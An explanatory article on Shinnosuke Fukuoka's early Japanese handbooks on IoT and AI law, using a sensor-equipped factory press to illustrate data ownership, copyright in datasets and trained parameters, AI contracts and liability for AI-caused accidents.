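# Shinnosuke Fukuoka's early books on IoT and AI law in Japan

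## The two books, their authors and the legal starting point

Shinnosuke Fukuoka (福岡真之介) is a Japanese lawyer who edited and co-wrote two early handbooks on the law of connected devices and artificial intelligence. The legal publisher Shojihomu released *IoT・AIの法律と戦略* ("Law and Strategy of the Internet of Things and Artificial Intelligence") in April 2017 and *AIの法律と論点* ("Artificial Intelligence: Law and Issues") in 2018. Japan had no statute on AI then. A company that wanted to put sensors in its machines or train a program on its customers' data had to work out its legal position from the Civil Code, intellectual property law, privacy rules and its own contracts.

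Fukuoka studied law at the University of Tokyo and Duke, according to the speaker's note in his lecture *AIのガバナンス* (2024) ("AI Governance"), and is a partner at the Tokyo firm Nishimura & Asahi. The firm's notice of Fukuoka, Kuwata and Ryoya's *Law and Strategy of the Internet of Things and Artificial Intelligence* lists his fields as AI, big data, IoT, mergers and insolvency, and names Japan Airlines, as debtor, and a creditor of the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox among his insolvency clients. He also sat on the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's committee on guidelines for AI and data contracts and the Cabinet Office's committee on principles for human-centred AI.

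### From connected devices to AI

Fukuoka edited the 299-page *IoT・AIの法律と戦略* (2017) and wrote it with Hiroshi Kuwata and Megumi Ryoya, two lawyers at the same firm. Its summary describes the Internet of Things (IoT) as a system in which objects, people and information all connect through the internet and control one another by exchanging information. This is wider than the usual sense of the term, which covers physical objects that exchange data and take commands over the internet. The lawyers wrote the book for companies, to explain the legal problems a business must solve when it introduces IoT, along with AI and big data.

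It is less clear what "strategy" adds to "law" in the title. The summary moves on from legal problems to companies and "the realisation of an IoT society", which suggests that the book advises on business choices as well as compliance. A manufacturer faces many such choices before any statute applies, such as whether to keep its sensor data secret or trade it, and what to ask of a supplier who wants a copy. This is an inference from a single sentence, but it fits a field in which the law left so much to contract.

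The contents list of Fukuoka, Kuwata and Ryoya's second edition of *IoT・AIの法律と戦略* (2019) begins with a part on how IoT and AI work and an outline of the law. Its first chapters are "The world that IoT changes" and "Basic knowledge of IoT", and the second of these starts with examples of IoT and AI in use, then covers the basic elements of IoT. The book therefore introduces the technology before the legal detail, and IoT before AI. The 2017 edition may have been arranged differently, but its summary also gives IoT priority. It defines IoT and mentions AI and big data as other things a company might introduce.

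By the end of 2017 attention had shifted to AI. That December, *ロボット/AI ニューズレター* (2017), Nishimura & Asahi's client newsletter on robots and AI, looked back on a year of AI boom and expressed mild regret that AI had still not won anything in Japan's annual buzzword awards. The title of the 2018 book fits this shift. It replaces "IoT" and "strategy" with 論点 ("points at issue"), the word Japanese lawyers use for questions that need to be argued out.

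Libraries also classified the books differently. The National Diet Library classed the 2017 book under information and society, and the prefectural library in Fukui shelved it with communications engineering. For the successor to the 2018 volume, Fukuoka's *AIの法律* (2020), the National Diet Library chose artificial intelligence, with "artificial intelligence: laws and regulations" as the subject heading. The publisher still marketed to practitioners, calling the 2020 volume essential reading for legal work on AI. The IoT book went into its second edition a year after the AI book first appeared, so AI had not simply replaced the older subject.

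Both books appeared between 2016 and 2018, when books on AI and law were coming out one after another in Japan, as Yokota (横田, 2019) recalled in *効率性や経済合理性を「ほどほどに」統御するための公法学*, a review essay on public law and economic efficiency. Yokota was reviewing *AIと憲法* ("AI and the Constitution", 2018), which stood out from the others. In it, mostly younger and mid-career academics asked how the state should uphold constitutional principles in the marketplace as well as in its own conduct. Fukuoka's team instead started from a company that was about to adopt the technology and had to resolve legal problems first.

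Little of the books' text is available without the printed volumes. The catalogue record and summary of the 2017 edition are public, as are the first lines of the 2019 edition's contents list, but the chapters are not. For the 2018 book, only the title and a library note that *AIの法律* revised and renamed it are available, and its length and contributors are unconfirmed. According to the firm's notice of Hirao, Fukuoka and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2020), eleven lawyers co-wrote that version, including a former police analyst of cyber attacks and specialists in finance and competition law. A chapter in any of these co-written books may therefore be a colleague's work. Fukuoka's separate newsletters and lectures are good evidence of how he approached the law, but not of what a given chapter contains.

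### A press, a sensor and a trained model

A metal press in a factory can illustrate the legal problems. The owner fits the press with a sensor that measures vibration and temperature, sends the readings over the internet, and can receive an instruction to slow the press down. Together, the press and sensor make a connected device. After a year, the owner has millions of readings and a maintenance log showing which days a bearing failed.

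The owner would like a warning before the next failure and hires an AI developer. Nishimura & Asahi described how such a project usually goes in its December 2017 newsletter. The user gives data to the developer. The developer writes a program, or brings one it has already written, and then turns the data into a training dataset that suits the program. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a Japanese public body, described this last step as collecting the sensor data, organizing it and attaching the correct labels in *開発基盤* ("Development infrastructure"), a section of its 2019 white paper on AI. In the factory, that means throwing out the week when the sensor had come loose and labeling each remaining hour "normal" or "failure within seven days".

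Training comes next. Suppose the program multiplies vibration by a number *a* and temperature by a number *b*, adds the two, and raises an alarm whenever the total exceeds a threshold *c*:

alarm if *a* × vibration + *b* × temperature > *c*

At first *a*, *b* and *c* are arbitrary, and the alarms are useless. The program runs through the labelled hours, compares its alarms with the labels, and adjusts the three numbers slightly to reduce the errors. It repeats this many times. The final values are the trained parameters, and the program together with those values is the trained model. Real systems have many more parameters. IPA gives a figure of 4 million for the network that chose moves in AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, and assumes three weeks of training on 50 graphics processors.

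After training, the model can process new readings. IPA treats this as a separate phase, which needs much less computing power and need not happen in the same place or at the same company. The developer may train the model on its own servers and install a copy at the factory, or it may keep the model and sell the factory only the warnings it produces. The technical difference is small, but it determines which company holds the parameters if the two have a dispute.

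A second factory with a similar press can build on an existing trained model. IPA's *利用動向* ("Trends in use"), a chapter of its 2017 white paper, describes how developers train such a model further on comparatively few examples to produce a derived model that performs very well. Leading companies were publishing some of their models and datasets for this purpose. Others were trying to monopolise high-quality data, in some cases by building AI into consumer services so that they could collect it. Anyone advising the press owner in 2017 had to consider both practices.

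The project has now produced raw readings, a dataset, a program and parameters, all of which have value. The readings came from the owner's machine. The developer cleaned the dataset, but the owner's maintenance staff supplied the knowledge behind its labels. The program and the parameters combine contributions from both companies that nobody can easily separate. The parameters are only three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, but a rival who copied them would have the result of the project without touching any object in the factory.

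### Why nobody owns the readings

Article 85 of Japan's Civil Code defines a "thing" as a tangible object. Ownership under Article 206, the right to freely use, profit from and dispose of a thing within the limits of the law, applies only to things in that sense. A factory owner therefore owns the press, the sensor and the disk that stores the readings, but not the readings themselves. If a departing engineer takes the disk, the owner can demand it back, but a claim based on ownership fails if the engineer only copies the file.

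The Tokyo District Court applied the rule to a digital asset in August 2015, in the insolvency of Mt. Gox. A customer asked the trustee to hand over bitcoins as the customer's own property. The court refused, holding that ownership requires a tangible object that can be exclusively controlled, and that bitcoin is not one. A claim to money in an insolvency is usually weaker than a right to take one's own property out of it.

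In *法律学（私法）におけるデータ・情報の位置付け*, a study of where data and information belong in private law, 小山 (2023) notes that the Roman jurist Gaius counted intangibles as things, as did Japan's old Civil Code of 1890, which never came into force. The drafters of the present Code chose to narrow the definition of things to tangible objects and put it in the general part, so it applies to the rest of the Code.

There is a practical case for leaving it narrow. Only one factory can run a given press at a time, so somebody must have the right to exclude the others, but any number of factories can use the same readings without wearing them out. Full ownership of data would also let its holder stop others from using what may be only facts about the world. The opposing argument is that whoever paid for the sensor and the year of collecting may not do so again if the first person to copy the file can use it for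 free. Legal scholars were still working on the problem well after Fukuoka's first editions. Morishita (2023), in *Application of Property Law to Data as Property*, considers the conventional view of property rights alongside the changing circumstances of data. 小山 proposes in a subtitle to move "from a theory of objects to a theory of conduct", that is, to ask what people may do with data rather than what kind of object it is.

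Fukuoka described the existing law in similar terms. In *An overview of Japanese law regarding data* (2019), an English-language newsletter, he wrote that Japan has no single "data law" but a patchwork of statutes. By default, anyone may use data in any way. Control over data exists only where the Copyright Act, the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information or a similar law grants it. The Japanese version, in Nishimura & Asahi's *ロボット/AI ニューズレター* (2019), sorts data into nine legal categories, including ordinary data with no special protection, data under contract, data protected by unfair competition law, data subject to intellectual property rights, data protected by general tort law, and personal data.

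These categories can overlap, which makes the scheme more useful in practice than looking for the owner. The press readings may be both a trade secret and subject to a contract with the developer. If the log shows which operator was on shift, part of the file is also personal data. Each category gives a different person a different power over the same file, and if none applies, anyone who can access the file is free to use it.

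The contract is the most flexible of these tools for the factory owner, because the parties can write in whatever limits on use they like. In 2017, however, nobody had settled how best to draft a data licence. A contract also binds only the parties to it, whereas the owner of a stolen disk can in principle claim it back from a stranger. If the developer promises not to pass on the readings but a third company ends up with a copy, the factory owner needs a statute to act against that company.

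Software can fall on either side of the same line. A control program that comes installed in the press is part of a machine, and rules written for goods apply to the machine as a whole. If the maker sends the same program as a download, no object changes hands, so rules about possessing a thing or demanding its return do not apply. The Product Liability Act, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, likewise covers only manufactured or processed movable things. Trained models are even harder to fit under these rules because their behavior can change after delivery. If the developer retrains the model on the summer's readings, the press that left the maker's warehouse in April may behave quite differently in October, even though its hardware is the same.

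## Rights in data, trained models and AI output

Copyright was an obvious way to protect the press owner's data and the developer's model, because it covers intangible things and arises without registration. Fukuoka's December 2017 newsletter examines how far copyright protects them.

He divided a project like the one at the press into six steps, from handing over the user's data to training the delivered model further. He grouped these steps into three legal stages: making the dataset, making the model and using the model.

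It is hard to tell how closely the handbooks follow this scheme. The catalogue summary of Fukuoka, Kuwata and Ryoya's second edition of *IoT・AIの法律と戦略* (2019) mentions building IoT and AI systems and handling personal and big data, which matches the first steps. It does not cover who holds rights in a model, a question the newsletter answers with reasons.

### Other people's works in the dataset

The press readings themselves raise no copyright problem, because a work in the legal sense is a creative expression of thoughts or feelings, and a temperature reading is a fact. But the developer might also download 20,000 photographs of cracked bearings from the web so that the detector can learn to recognise them. Many of these photographs will be works, and copying them without permission would normally infringe copyright.

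Article 47-7 of Japan's Copyright Act, an exception enacted in 2009, let people record and adapt works as far as computer analysis required. IPA pointed out in the legal chapter of its 2017 white paper that the exception also covered commercial analysis. Britain's 2014 exception and a German bill of February 2017 applied only to non-commercial research.

The Japanese exception did not allow anyone to distribute the copies. A company that sold such a dataset to the public or put it online would infringe the rights of transfer and public transmission. Fukuoka concluded that this restricted any business that compiled datasets from other people's works and sold them. The developer could train its own detector on the photographs but could not sell the labelled collection to other developers. In the United States, by contrast, researchers shared image collections such as ImageNet. Some people called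 for something similar in Japan, but there was also a fear that sellers would call ordinary works "training data" and distribute them whole.

IPA also recorded doubts about whether the Article's term "statistical" analysis included deep learning, and whether one company could prepare a dataset for another to analyse.

The Diet replaced the rule in 2018. Article 30-4, in force since January 2019, permits any kind of use of a work, as far as necessary, if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it nor to let others enjoy them. Its examples include data analysis, and it drops the old rule's word "statistical". The developer can now supply the photographs to other companies for training, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owners' interests. In *The use of copyrighted works in data sets for machine learning*, Fukuoka (2019) expected developers in Japan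 to use more copyrighted works, both foreign and domestic, but also discussed the remaining uncertainties.

According to guidance that the Agency for Cultural Affairs issued in March 2024, a developer with more than one purpose loses the exception if it also intends the model to reproduce the creative expression in the training works. The fault detector is a safe case because it issues warnings and never shows anyone a photograph. AI answers that use news articles are a harder case because they may give readers some of the original expression. In August 2025 the newspaper companies Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi sued the AI search company Perplexity over its use of their articles in such answers.

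Scholars still disagree about how much control copyright owners should have. Masahiro Kurita of Nagoya University, in *AI・機械学習と個人の権利* ("AI, machine learning and individual rights"), warns that having to identify every owner of scraped material and ask for permission could make training prohibitively expensive. He also accepts the main opposing argument, that the power to refuse and negotiate a price secures creators' economic independence.

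### Protecting the dataset itself

Labelling data takes a lot of work, and knowing which data to collect and how to process it takes experience, but the Copyright Act does not directly reward either. Under Article 12-2, a database is a work only if its selection of information or its systematic structure is creative. Fukuoka noticed that more general-purpose databases are more useful for training, but tend to have a standard selection and structure, so they may not qualify. The press owner's file, which lists readings in time order under each machine's number, is a very standard database.

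Court decisions had already shown the difficulty of protecting data. In 2000 the Tokyo District Court held that copyright protected the telephone company NTT's business directory because its classification of trades was original. A year later the same court found no creativity in a database of Japanese cars, but held that a rival had committed a tort by copying the data. In 2011 the Supreme Court narrowed that alternative by holding that using material outside copyright is a tort only if it harms a separate legally protected interest.

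Trade secret law protects information that is useful, not publicly known, and managed as a secret. A factory that keeps its sensor readings to itself can meet these conditions much more easily than a company that sells the same readings to many subscribers. In 2017, a company selling data this way had little to rely on except its contracts.

The 2018 reform of the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, in force since July 2019, filled part of this gap by protecting shared data with limited access. For the data to qualify, a business must supply it to particular recipients, hold a substantial quantity of it in electronic form, and control access electronically, for example with passwords. If someone steals a subscriber's password, downloads the readings and sells them to another manufacturer that knows of the theft, the owner can seek an injunction and damages against that manufacturer even without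 a contract between them. The Act imposes criminal penalties for misusing trade secrets, but not for misusing this kind of data.

The original definition of shared data excluded anything its holder managed as a secret. Data that a company managed as a secret but that had become publicly known was therefore neither a trade secret nor shared data. A further reform, in force since April 2024, narrowed the exclusion to actual trade secrets.

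### Copyright in trained parameters

Fukuoka distinguished a model's program from its trained parameters. Copyright probably protects a large or complex program. But where developers build on general-purpose or open-source software, their programs differ little, and the parameters give a model its competitive edge.

A computer produces a trained model's parameters automatically, so they may express nobody's thoughts or feelings and involve no creativity. Fukuoka suggested that one could still find a human creative contribution in them, because people design the neural network and the parameters result from its structure and training. He also considered treating the program and parameters as one program. This does not resolve the question, because copying part of a work infringes copyright only if that part is creative, so the parameters' own creativity would still matter if someone copied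 only them. Neither the statute nor any court had settled the matter, and he left it open.

The case for protection looks weaker. If training gives the press detector the values *a* = 2, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 90, the developer has chosen the kind of formula but found those values by calculation. Similarly, a scientist who designs an ingenious experiment influences the measurements but gets no copyright in them.

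Fukuoka returned to the question within months. He sat on the government committee for AI and data contracts and led the team of six lawyers and a patent attorney behind the AI volume of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *AI・データの利用に関する契約ガイドライン* (2018) ("Contract Guidelines on the Use of AI and Data"). The team took a firmer position than the newsletter, concluding that parameters are probably not works because it is hard to call the arrangement of the numbers a creative expression of thoughts or feelings.

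### Retrained and distilled models

If the factory retrains the detector on summer readings and the values become 2.1, 0.4 and 88, the program stays the same, so the developer still holds the copyright in that part of the derived model. Rights in the parameters depend on whether copyright protects them, which Fukuoka had left open. If it doesn't, anyone with access to the parameters may use and alter them, and the developer has no claim to the new values. If it does, altering them normally requires permission, and the developer may have rights in the new values as a derivative work.

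Even then, Article 47-3 may give the factory a defence. It lets anyone who owns a copy of a program reproduce and adapt it as far as necessary for their own use on a computer. If the parameters count as part of the program, a factory that owns its copy could probably retrain the detector for its own press, though it could not sell the result.

Fukuoka's team at the ministry gave original developers even less protection. In its view, even if copyright did cover parameters, the new values usually would not derive from the old ones in the sense that infringement requires, because they result from a new round of training. This argument is less convincing for retraining than for some other methods, since in retraining the computer starts from the old values and may change them only slightly.

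The argument is stronger for distillation, in which a company trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. A rival that subscribes to the warning service could feed it thousands of combinations of vibration and temperature, record which ones set off the alarm, and train its own program on that record. The rival would never see *a*, *b* or *c*, and might arrive at 4, 1 and 180 instead of 2, 0.5 and 90. Doubling all three numbers leaves the alarms unchanged, so comparing the parameters would not prove that the rival had copied anything.

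IPA explained that a patent could help here because a patent holder does not have to prove copying. The developer's invention would first have to pass the usual tests of novelty and inventiveness, and a simple weighted sum of vibration and temperature would be unlikely to pass.

### Why contracts and secrecy came first

Fukuoka concluded that, for the time being, the realistic way to protect a model was to settle the rights by contract and keep the model as a trade secret. A contract can restrict the use of parameters whether or not copyright covers them, but it binds only the companies that sign it. Trade secret law can also apply to outsiders who steal the parameters, but only if the holder has kept them secret, for example through confidentiality clauses.

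Neither method is easy to enforce. The factory could retrain the model on its own computers without the developer knowing. A clause that only forbids "use" of the parameters may not cover retraining or distillation, so the ministry's drafting team advised companies to name those activities explicitly. It also suggested restricting conduct that an outsider can observe, such as selling a similar service in the same market for a fixed period, but warned that this could break competition law.

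The first edition of the IoT book predates most of the official advice on these contracts. The ministry's companion volume on data contracts mentions two earlier guidelines. The first, from October 2015, assumed that the parties already knew who held rights in the data. The second, on how to agree on who may use the data, came out in May 2017, a month after the book.

The 2018 guidelines start with what happens if the contract has no term on the point. The team treated the program that trains the model separately from the program that runs it. The table applies its analysis to the press but leaves out trade secrecy and personal data law. The terms in the last column are examples.

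| Item | Position without a contract term | A term the companies might agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor readings | Any company with access may use them | The developer uses them only for this detector and then deletes them |
| Training dataset | The same, unless it qualifies as a database work | The developer keeps it for maintenance |
| Training program | The developer normally holds the copyright | The factory gets a licence to retrain its own detector |
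| Trained parameters | Any company with access may use them | The developer may reuse them, but not for named rivals for two years |
| Program that runs the model | The developer normally holds the copyright | The factory may run it at all its sites |

In negotiations, both companies tend to ask for all the rights. The factory has paid for the work, supplied the data and explained what a failing bearing looks like. The developer worries that signing away the model will prevent it from building detectors for anyone else. Fukuoka's team advised companies to look beyond ownership and agree on what each may do with the model, for how long and for which customers. How they divide the rights depends on factors such as the value of each side's data and know-how, the cost of the work, and the price. There is no formula for weighing these factors, so a strong negotiator may still get most of what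 it wants. However, a large company that forces a small developer to hand over its rights without proper payment may be abusing a superior bargaining position under the Antimonopoly Act.

One of the team's examples resembles the press case. A machine manufacturer supplies images of its products to a developer, which trains a model to find scratches. The manufacturer fears that competitors will learn about its factory through the model. It could take all the rights and refuse the developer any reuse, or license reuse for limited purposes. The team also described a compromise in which the developer may reuse the model but may not work for certain competitors for a set period. This is probably the best deal for the press owner, because it protects the owner's lead while the information is current and gives the developer a reason to charge less.

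The developer needs separate permission to reuse the readings, because a typical confidentiality agreement forbids using them for another purpose and requires the developer to delete them at the end. Fukuoka's team considered such an agreement in a case about monitoring equipment and concluded that parameters are different data from the images used to produce them. The developer could therefore reuse the parameters for another customer without breaching the agreement, but could not keep the images for the next round of training. An ordinary confidentiality agreement is thus unlikely to cover a model trained on a press owner's readings. A developer that wants to combine readings from several manufacturers can ask each for permission to use its readings solely to improve the detector, and promise all of them the updated version.

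The guidelines are not binding. In its comments on the draft, the Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association asked for a sentence in the AI volume stating that the guidelines do not restrict freedom of contract, and the final version includes one. *Data Transaction Contracts and Practice* (Fukuoka and Matsumura, 2019) is a book about data contracts. In October 2020 a Tokyo Bar Association centre presented lessons from a mock trial about a food manufacturer that gave a developer 10,000 product images to train a defect detector. The lawyers wanted to know what could go wrong when companies used a conventional software contract for such a project.

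The ministry still relies on contracts, and in February 2025 it published a checklist for companies that use or develop AI. The checklist covers what a supplier may do with a customer's inputs and who may use the outputs. Gai Matsushita, a member of Fukuoka's 2018 team, was a chief drafter, according to Nishimura & Asahi's *Checklist for Contracts Regarding AI Utilization and Development* (2025). He chaired the ministry's study group on AI contracts, which included one other member of that team but not Fukuoka. In July 2025 Shiho Nagano, a ministry official, presented the checklist alongside the ministry's general guidelines for AI businesses.

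### Is AI output a work?

Copyright protects the expression of human thoughts or feelings, so something an AI makes may not be a work. Fukuoka raised this question in 2017 but did not pursue it.

In 2016 a government committee proposed a test for authorship, which IPA summarised. A person who uses AI as a tool is the author of the result if they intended to create something and made a creative contribution to it. A simple instruction is not enough. IPA applied the test to music. For "Daddy's Car", a composer asked a Sony program for a song in the style of the Beatles, then arranged the result and wrote lyrics, which IPA counted as a creative contribution. IPA thought that the classical pieces the University of Málaga's program Iamus composed on its own probably had no copyright.

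Some people wanted to protect such output anyway, so that competitors could not take for free what someone else had paid to produce. Others worried that a program that composes in minutes could fill the market with protected works. A weaker right for AI output might not work either, because its owner could claim to have composed the music personally. Japan has not followed Britain, whose 1988 Act protects computer-generated works for 50 years and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author.

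The Agency for Cultural Affairs kept the human-contribution test in its 2024 guidance and added factors such as how detailed the instructions were and how many attempts the user made. Police in Chiba applied similar reasoning in November 2025, when they referred a man to prosecutors on suspicion of copying an image that someone else had generated with Stable Diffusion, reportedly using more than 20,000 prompts. The referral shows that the police thought AI output could be a work if a person had contributed enough to it, though a referral is not a judgment.

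Patent law also requires a human inventor. In January 2025 the Intellectual Property High Court held that an AI cannot be one under the current Patent Act. An engineer who notices a pattern in the detector's warnings and designs a better bearing can still apply for a patent as the inventor.

A warning such as "Bearing 3 is likely to fail within seven days" is a short statement about a machine, and copyright would not protect it even if an engineer had written it. Such warnings still have commercial value, because a rival could use a log of readings and the matching warnings to distil the model. The contract should therefore specify who may keep that log and whether they may train another model on it.

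## Liability for accidents and the regulation of AI businesses

A missed warning can also lead to injury. The public descriptions of Fukuoka's handbooks, including the catalogue summaries for the first and second editions of the IoT book, do not mention accidents, so they don't show who the lawyers thought should pay when a machine hurts somebody.

The best evidence of Fukuoka's own view is his remarks as a member of the Cabinet Office committee. Ayako Matsumoto and Junko Watanabe (2018) cite them in *AI社会7原則が企業行動に与える影響* ("How seven principles for an AI society affect companies"), a newsletter from his firm, to support defining the limits of each business's responsibility in advance, as far as possible. They reason that it can be hard to find out afterwards who was at fault, because a model's behaviour depends partly on the data its user feeds it and even its developer may be unable to explain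 a decision. Their advice doesn't settle who pays when businesses haven't defined those limits, which depends on the general law.

### One injured worker, three possible defendants

Suppose the maker of the press releases an AI-controlled version. A camera films the opening, and a model supplied by a separate developer stops the ram when it recognises a hand. The developer trained the model on bare hands and white gloves. Later, the factory gives workers grey gloves, the model misclassifies a glove as metal, and the ram crushes a worker's fingers.

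Workers' compensation insurance covers treatment and part of the lost wages, whoever was at fault, but not pain and suffering. The worker has to sue for the rest. The factory has a duty under the employment contract to keep its staff safe. The worker has no contract with the maker or the developer, so claims against them rest on negligence under Article 709 of the Civil Code or on product liability under the Product Liability Act of 1994.

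A defendant is negligent if they could have foreseen the harm and failed to take the steps that someone in their position should have taken to prevent it. More dangerous activities require more care. If the manual required the factory to test the press after any change in work clothing, the factory's managers could have foreseen the accident and should have run the test. If nobody told them to test it, the case against the factory is weaker and the case against the developer is stronger, since gloves come in many colours and a careful developer would probably have tested several.

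The worker must also prove that the ram would have stopped if the defendant had taken care, and that such an injury is a normal consequence of the failure to do so. An expert could test the first point by retraining the model on grey gloves and running the footage of the accident through it, if the footage still exists.

Under product liability, an injured person must prove a defect instead of negligence. The Act covers only tangible goods, so a model on its own is not a product, but a press with the model built in is one. Because the model is part of the press, the press's maker is liable for the model's mistakes even if it took every care. The developer supplied only software, so the worker must prove negligence to recover damages from it. This is awkward because the developer, which made the mistake, is held to the more lenient rule.

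A product is defective if it lacks the safety it should ordinarily have, given its nature, its foreseeable use and when the maker delivered it. Susumu Hirano of Chuo University sorts defects into three types in *AIネットワークと製造物責任* (2018) ("AI networks and product liability"). If the camera on this one press was crooked and so did not meet its specification, the press has a manufacturing defect. If every press in the model line fails to detect grey gloves, that is a design defect. If the maker knew of the weakness, could not remove it and did not mention it in the manual, that is a warning defect.

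Hirano concentrates on design defects, which he considers the central category, and draws heavily on American law. American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design was available and compare its costs with its benefits. A light curtain, which stops the press when anything interrupts one of its beams, might have saved the worker's fingers at modest cost. This comparison is much like a negligence inquiry, so Hirano prefers the term "defect liability" to "no-fault liability".

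The maker has a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge at the time of delivery did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the best knowledge available, even if this maker did not have it. I doubt that the AI's opacity would give the maker this defence here. Nobody may be able to explain why the network mistook the glove for metal, but an afternoon of testing with grey gloves would have shown that it did. Updates are a harder problem, because the defect must exist at delivery. The worker may struggle to show this if the press became dangerous only after the developer sent a new version of the model over the internet.

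Under both laws, the worker bears the burden of proof. Tanaka, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Japan*, a lawyers' guide to the country's AI rules, note that neither law presumes a defect or causation, though courts have sometimes eased the burden when the injured person could not get enough information about the product. Hirano gives the example of a 2013 Tokyo High Court case over a military helicopter that came down after its engine lost power. The court held that the plaintiff did not have to identify the specific defect, because the helicopter had been properly maintained and was in normal use.

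An American ruling of the same year went further. The driver of a Toyota Camry said the car had accelerated by itself, and Toyota replied that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. The experts could not determine the cause. The court let the case go to a jury, partly because Toyota's software kept no record of its own failures and the company could not benefit from the missing records. Hirano warned makers of AI products to expect similar treatment. For the press maker, the lesson is to log the camera's images and the model's outputs.

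The maker's managers have their own reasons to act on such records. Tanaka and colleagues point out that a car manufacturer may be criminally liable for later deaths and injuries if it knows its driving system is defective and does not recall the cars. Company officers who act in bad faith or with gross negligence can also be personally liable for damages.

### Who should bear the loss in the end

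Whoever compensates the worker may try to recover the money from someone else. In *AIの法規整をめぐる基本的な考え方* (2017) ("Basic ideas on the legal regulation of AI"), Hatsuru Morita, a law professor at Tohoku University, asked which rule would do most to prevent accidents. He assumed that nobody can build perfect AI, because a developer cannot foresee every situation. Safety therefore depends on the developer, the maker and the user each taking care and passing accurate information from one to the next.

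Some invented figures show why this matters. In this example, which leaves out the maker, an accident costs 100 million yen. The developer can test the model on more kinds of clothing, and the factory can check the press whenever its equipment changes. The amounts are in millions of yen a year.

| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Chance of an accident | Expected loss | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
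| None | 0 | 5% | 5 | 5 |
| Factory checks | 0.5 | 4% | 4 | 4.5 |
| Developer tests | 1 | 2% | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1% | 1 | 2.5 |

It is cheapest for both to take care. If the developer always has to pay, it will test, but the factory has no financial reason to spend 0.5 million on checks and the total stays at 3 million. Now suppose the developer pays only if it was negligent. It tests in order to escape liability, and the factory, which bears the remaining losses, saves money by checking. Strict liability works too if the developer can escape it by showing that the factory was careless. Morita recommended one or other of these two rules. He concluded that Japanese tort and product liability law already had broadly this structure, and that companies should not make too much of the legal uncertainty. (Japanese courts usually reduce damages for the other side's carelessness instead of refusing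 them altogether, so the fit is approximate.)

Choosing between the two is harder. A business that escapes liability by being careful has no reason to limit how often it runs the machine or how many it sells. Only the party that bears the remaining losses has that incentive, which Morita thought mattered more for makers and users than for developers. He also expected courts to find it easier to judge whether a user had followed the instructions than whether a developer had tested enough, which is an argument for rules based on the user's conduct.

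The reassuring conclusion assumes, as Morita acknowledged, that everyone can prove what caused the accident. He expected this to become extremely difficult as AI grew more opaque, and suggested shifting the burden of proof or regulating safety directly in those cases. The conclusion is also weaker for small developers. One that could never pay 100 million yen has less than that to lose from an accident, unless it must carry insurance.

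Hirano's article describes what happens when the assumption fails. The press maker has paid the worker and wants to recover the money from the developer, so it must show that the fault lay in the model, not in the camera, the wiring or the way its own engineers connected them. If the model is too opaque for that, the maker bears the loss and the damage to its reputation. Hirano considered this unfair and harmful, since the developer has less reason to improve its AI and makers may give up useful products. Machines that rely on other connected systems have more possible sources of fault. When a self-driving car exchanges data with roadside equipment, for example, the fault may lie in either.

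Case law helps the worker by allowing a court to infer from an unexplained failure that the press was defective. It does little for the maker, because this inference does not identify the part that failed. Fukuoka's advice to allocate responsibility beforehand is most useful here. When negotiating the supply contract, the maker still has some bargaining power and can insist on logs, tests under listed conditions and a promise of compensation. Matsumoto and Watanabe mention a suggestion by another committee member, Oya, that compulsory insurance might help where nobody can determine how to divide responsibility between the parties.

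### The ministry's answers in 2026

Eight years later there was still no settled case law. Some businesses told the government that unclear liability made them hesitate to develop or adopt AI. In April 2026 the economy ministry published *AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き* (2026), a guide to applying existing civil liability law to AI. The guide creates no new rules and does not bind the courts.

The ministry's study group divided AI by how people use it. Assistive AI informs a person who makes the final decision. The group put most current systems in this category and held their users to the ordinary standard of care, which using AI neither raises nor lowers. In one example, a delivery driver follows a suggested route onto a road unsuitable for the truck and has an accident. The driver is normally at fault, because route software does not judge the safety of the road ahead. The employer is liable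 for the driver, and might also be at fault itself if it had ordered its drivers always to follow the software's routes. The bearing detector is also assistive, so a factory that tells its staff to keep the press running until an alarm sounds risks being at fault for that instruction.

Developers of assistive AI rarely have to pay damages to third parties, provided they explain its limits. The study group relied on a 2018 judgment of the Fukushima District Court, which rejected a claim against the makers of a car navigation system after a driver followed its directions down an overgrown lane and scratched the car.

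The model that stops the ram is different, because nobody can check its decision before the press closes. The study group called this type substitutive AI and set two conditions for using it. There must be a real need to leave the decision to the machine, and the system must be accurate and safe enough, which for now generally means at least as good as an ordinary person doing the same work. If better automatic systems become the norm, AI may be judged against them instead. On that reasoning, an AI guard that performs worse than a common light curtain would be hard to defend. The group was willing to weigh gains in efficiency against risk in borderline cases, but not where life or health is at stake.

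If the guard meets both conditions, the factory does not have to check every decision. It must set up the process properly and keep monitoring it, for example by testing the guard after a change of gloves and adding a separate safeguard where the model is weak. The developer and the maker have greater duties than they would for assistive AI. They should build in reasonable protections and tell the factory when the risk rises.

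The group took this idea from Supreme Court cases on cash machines. In 1993 the court protected a bank that had paid someone who used a genuine card and the right PIN, and in 2003 it required banks to take care over the payment system as a whole. The analogy is helpful but imperfect, because those cases concerned payments to the wrong person rather than physical injury, and the rule at issue was not part of tort law.

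One member objected that people pay less attention when they work alongside a very accurate system, so it may be unfair to treat every missed error as negligence. This objection also applies to assistive AI. The group recorded it but did not adopt it.

The ministry kept to the old position that software is not a product, but a machine containing it is. The European Union, by contrast, has revised its directive to include software, and member states must put the revised directive into national law by December 2026. The ministry also did not try to specify exactly how businesses should divide the loss among themselves. It left out cases in which the developer, the provider and the user are three separate companies, which is unfortunate because the press accident is one of them.

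### Personal data in the factory

The camera that guards the ram also films the staff, and footage of a recognisable worker is personal information under the Act on the Protection of Personal Information. The Act covers information that can identify a living person, alone or when easily combined with other information. The second edition advertised advice on パーソナルデータ ("personal data"), a looser term than the Act's "personal information".

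A major reform of the Act took full effect on 30 May 2017, a few weeks after the first edition came out. It ended the exemption for businesses that held data on no more than 5,000 people, so even a small factory had to comply. It also required businesses, in principle, to get consent before acquiring sensitive information such as medical history.

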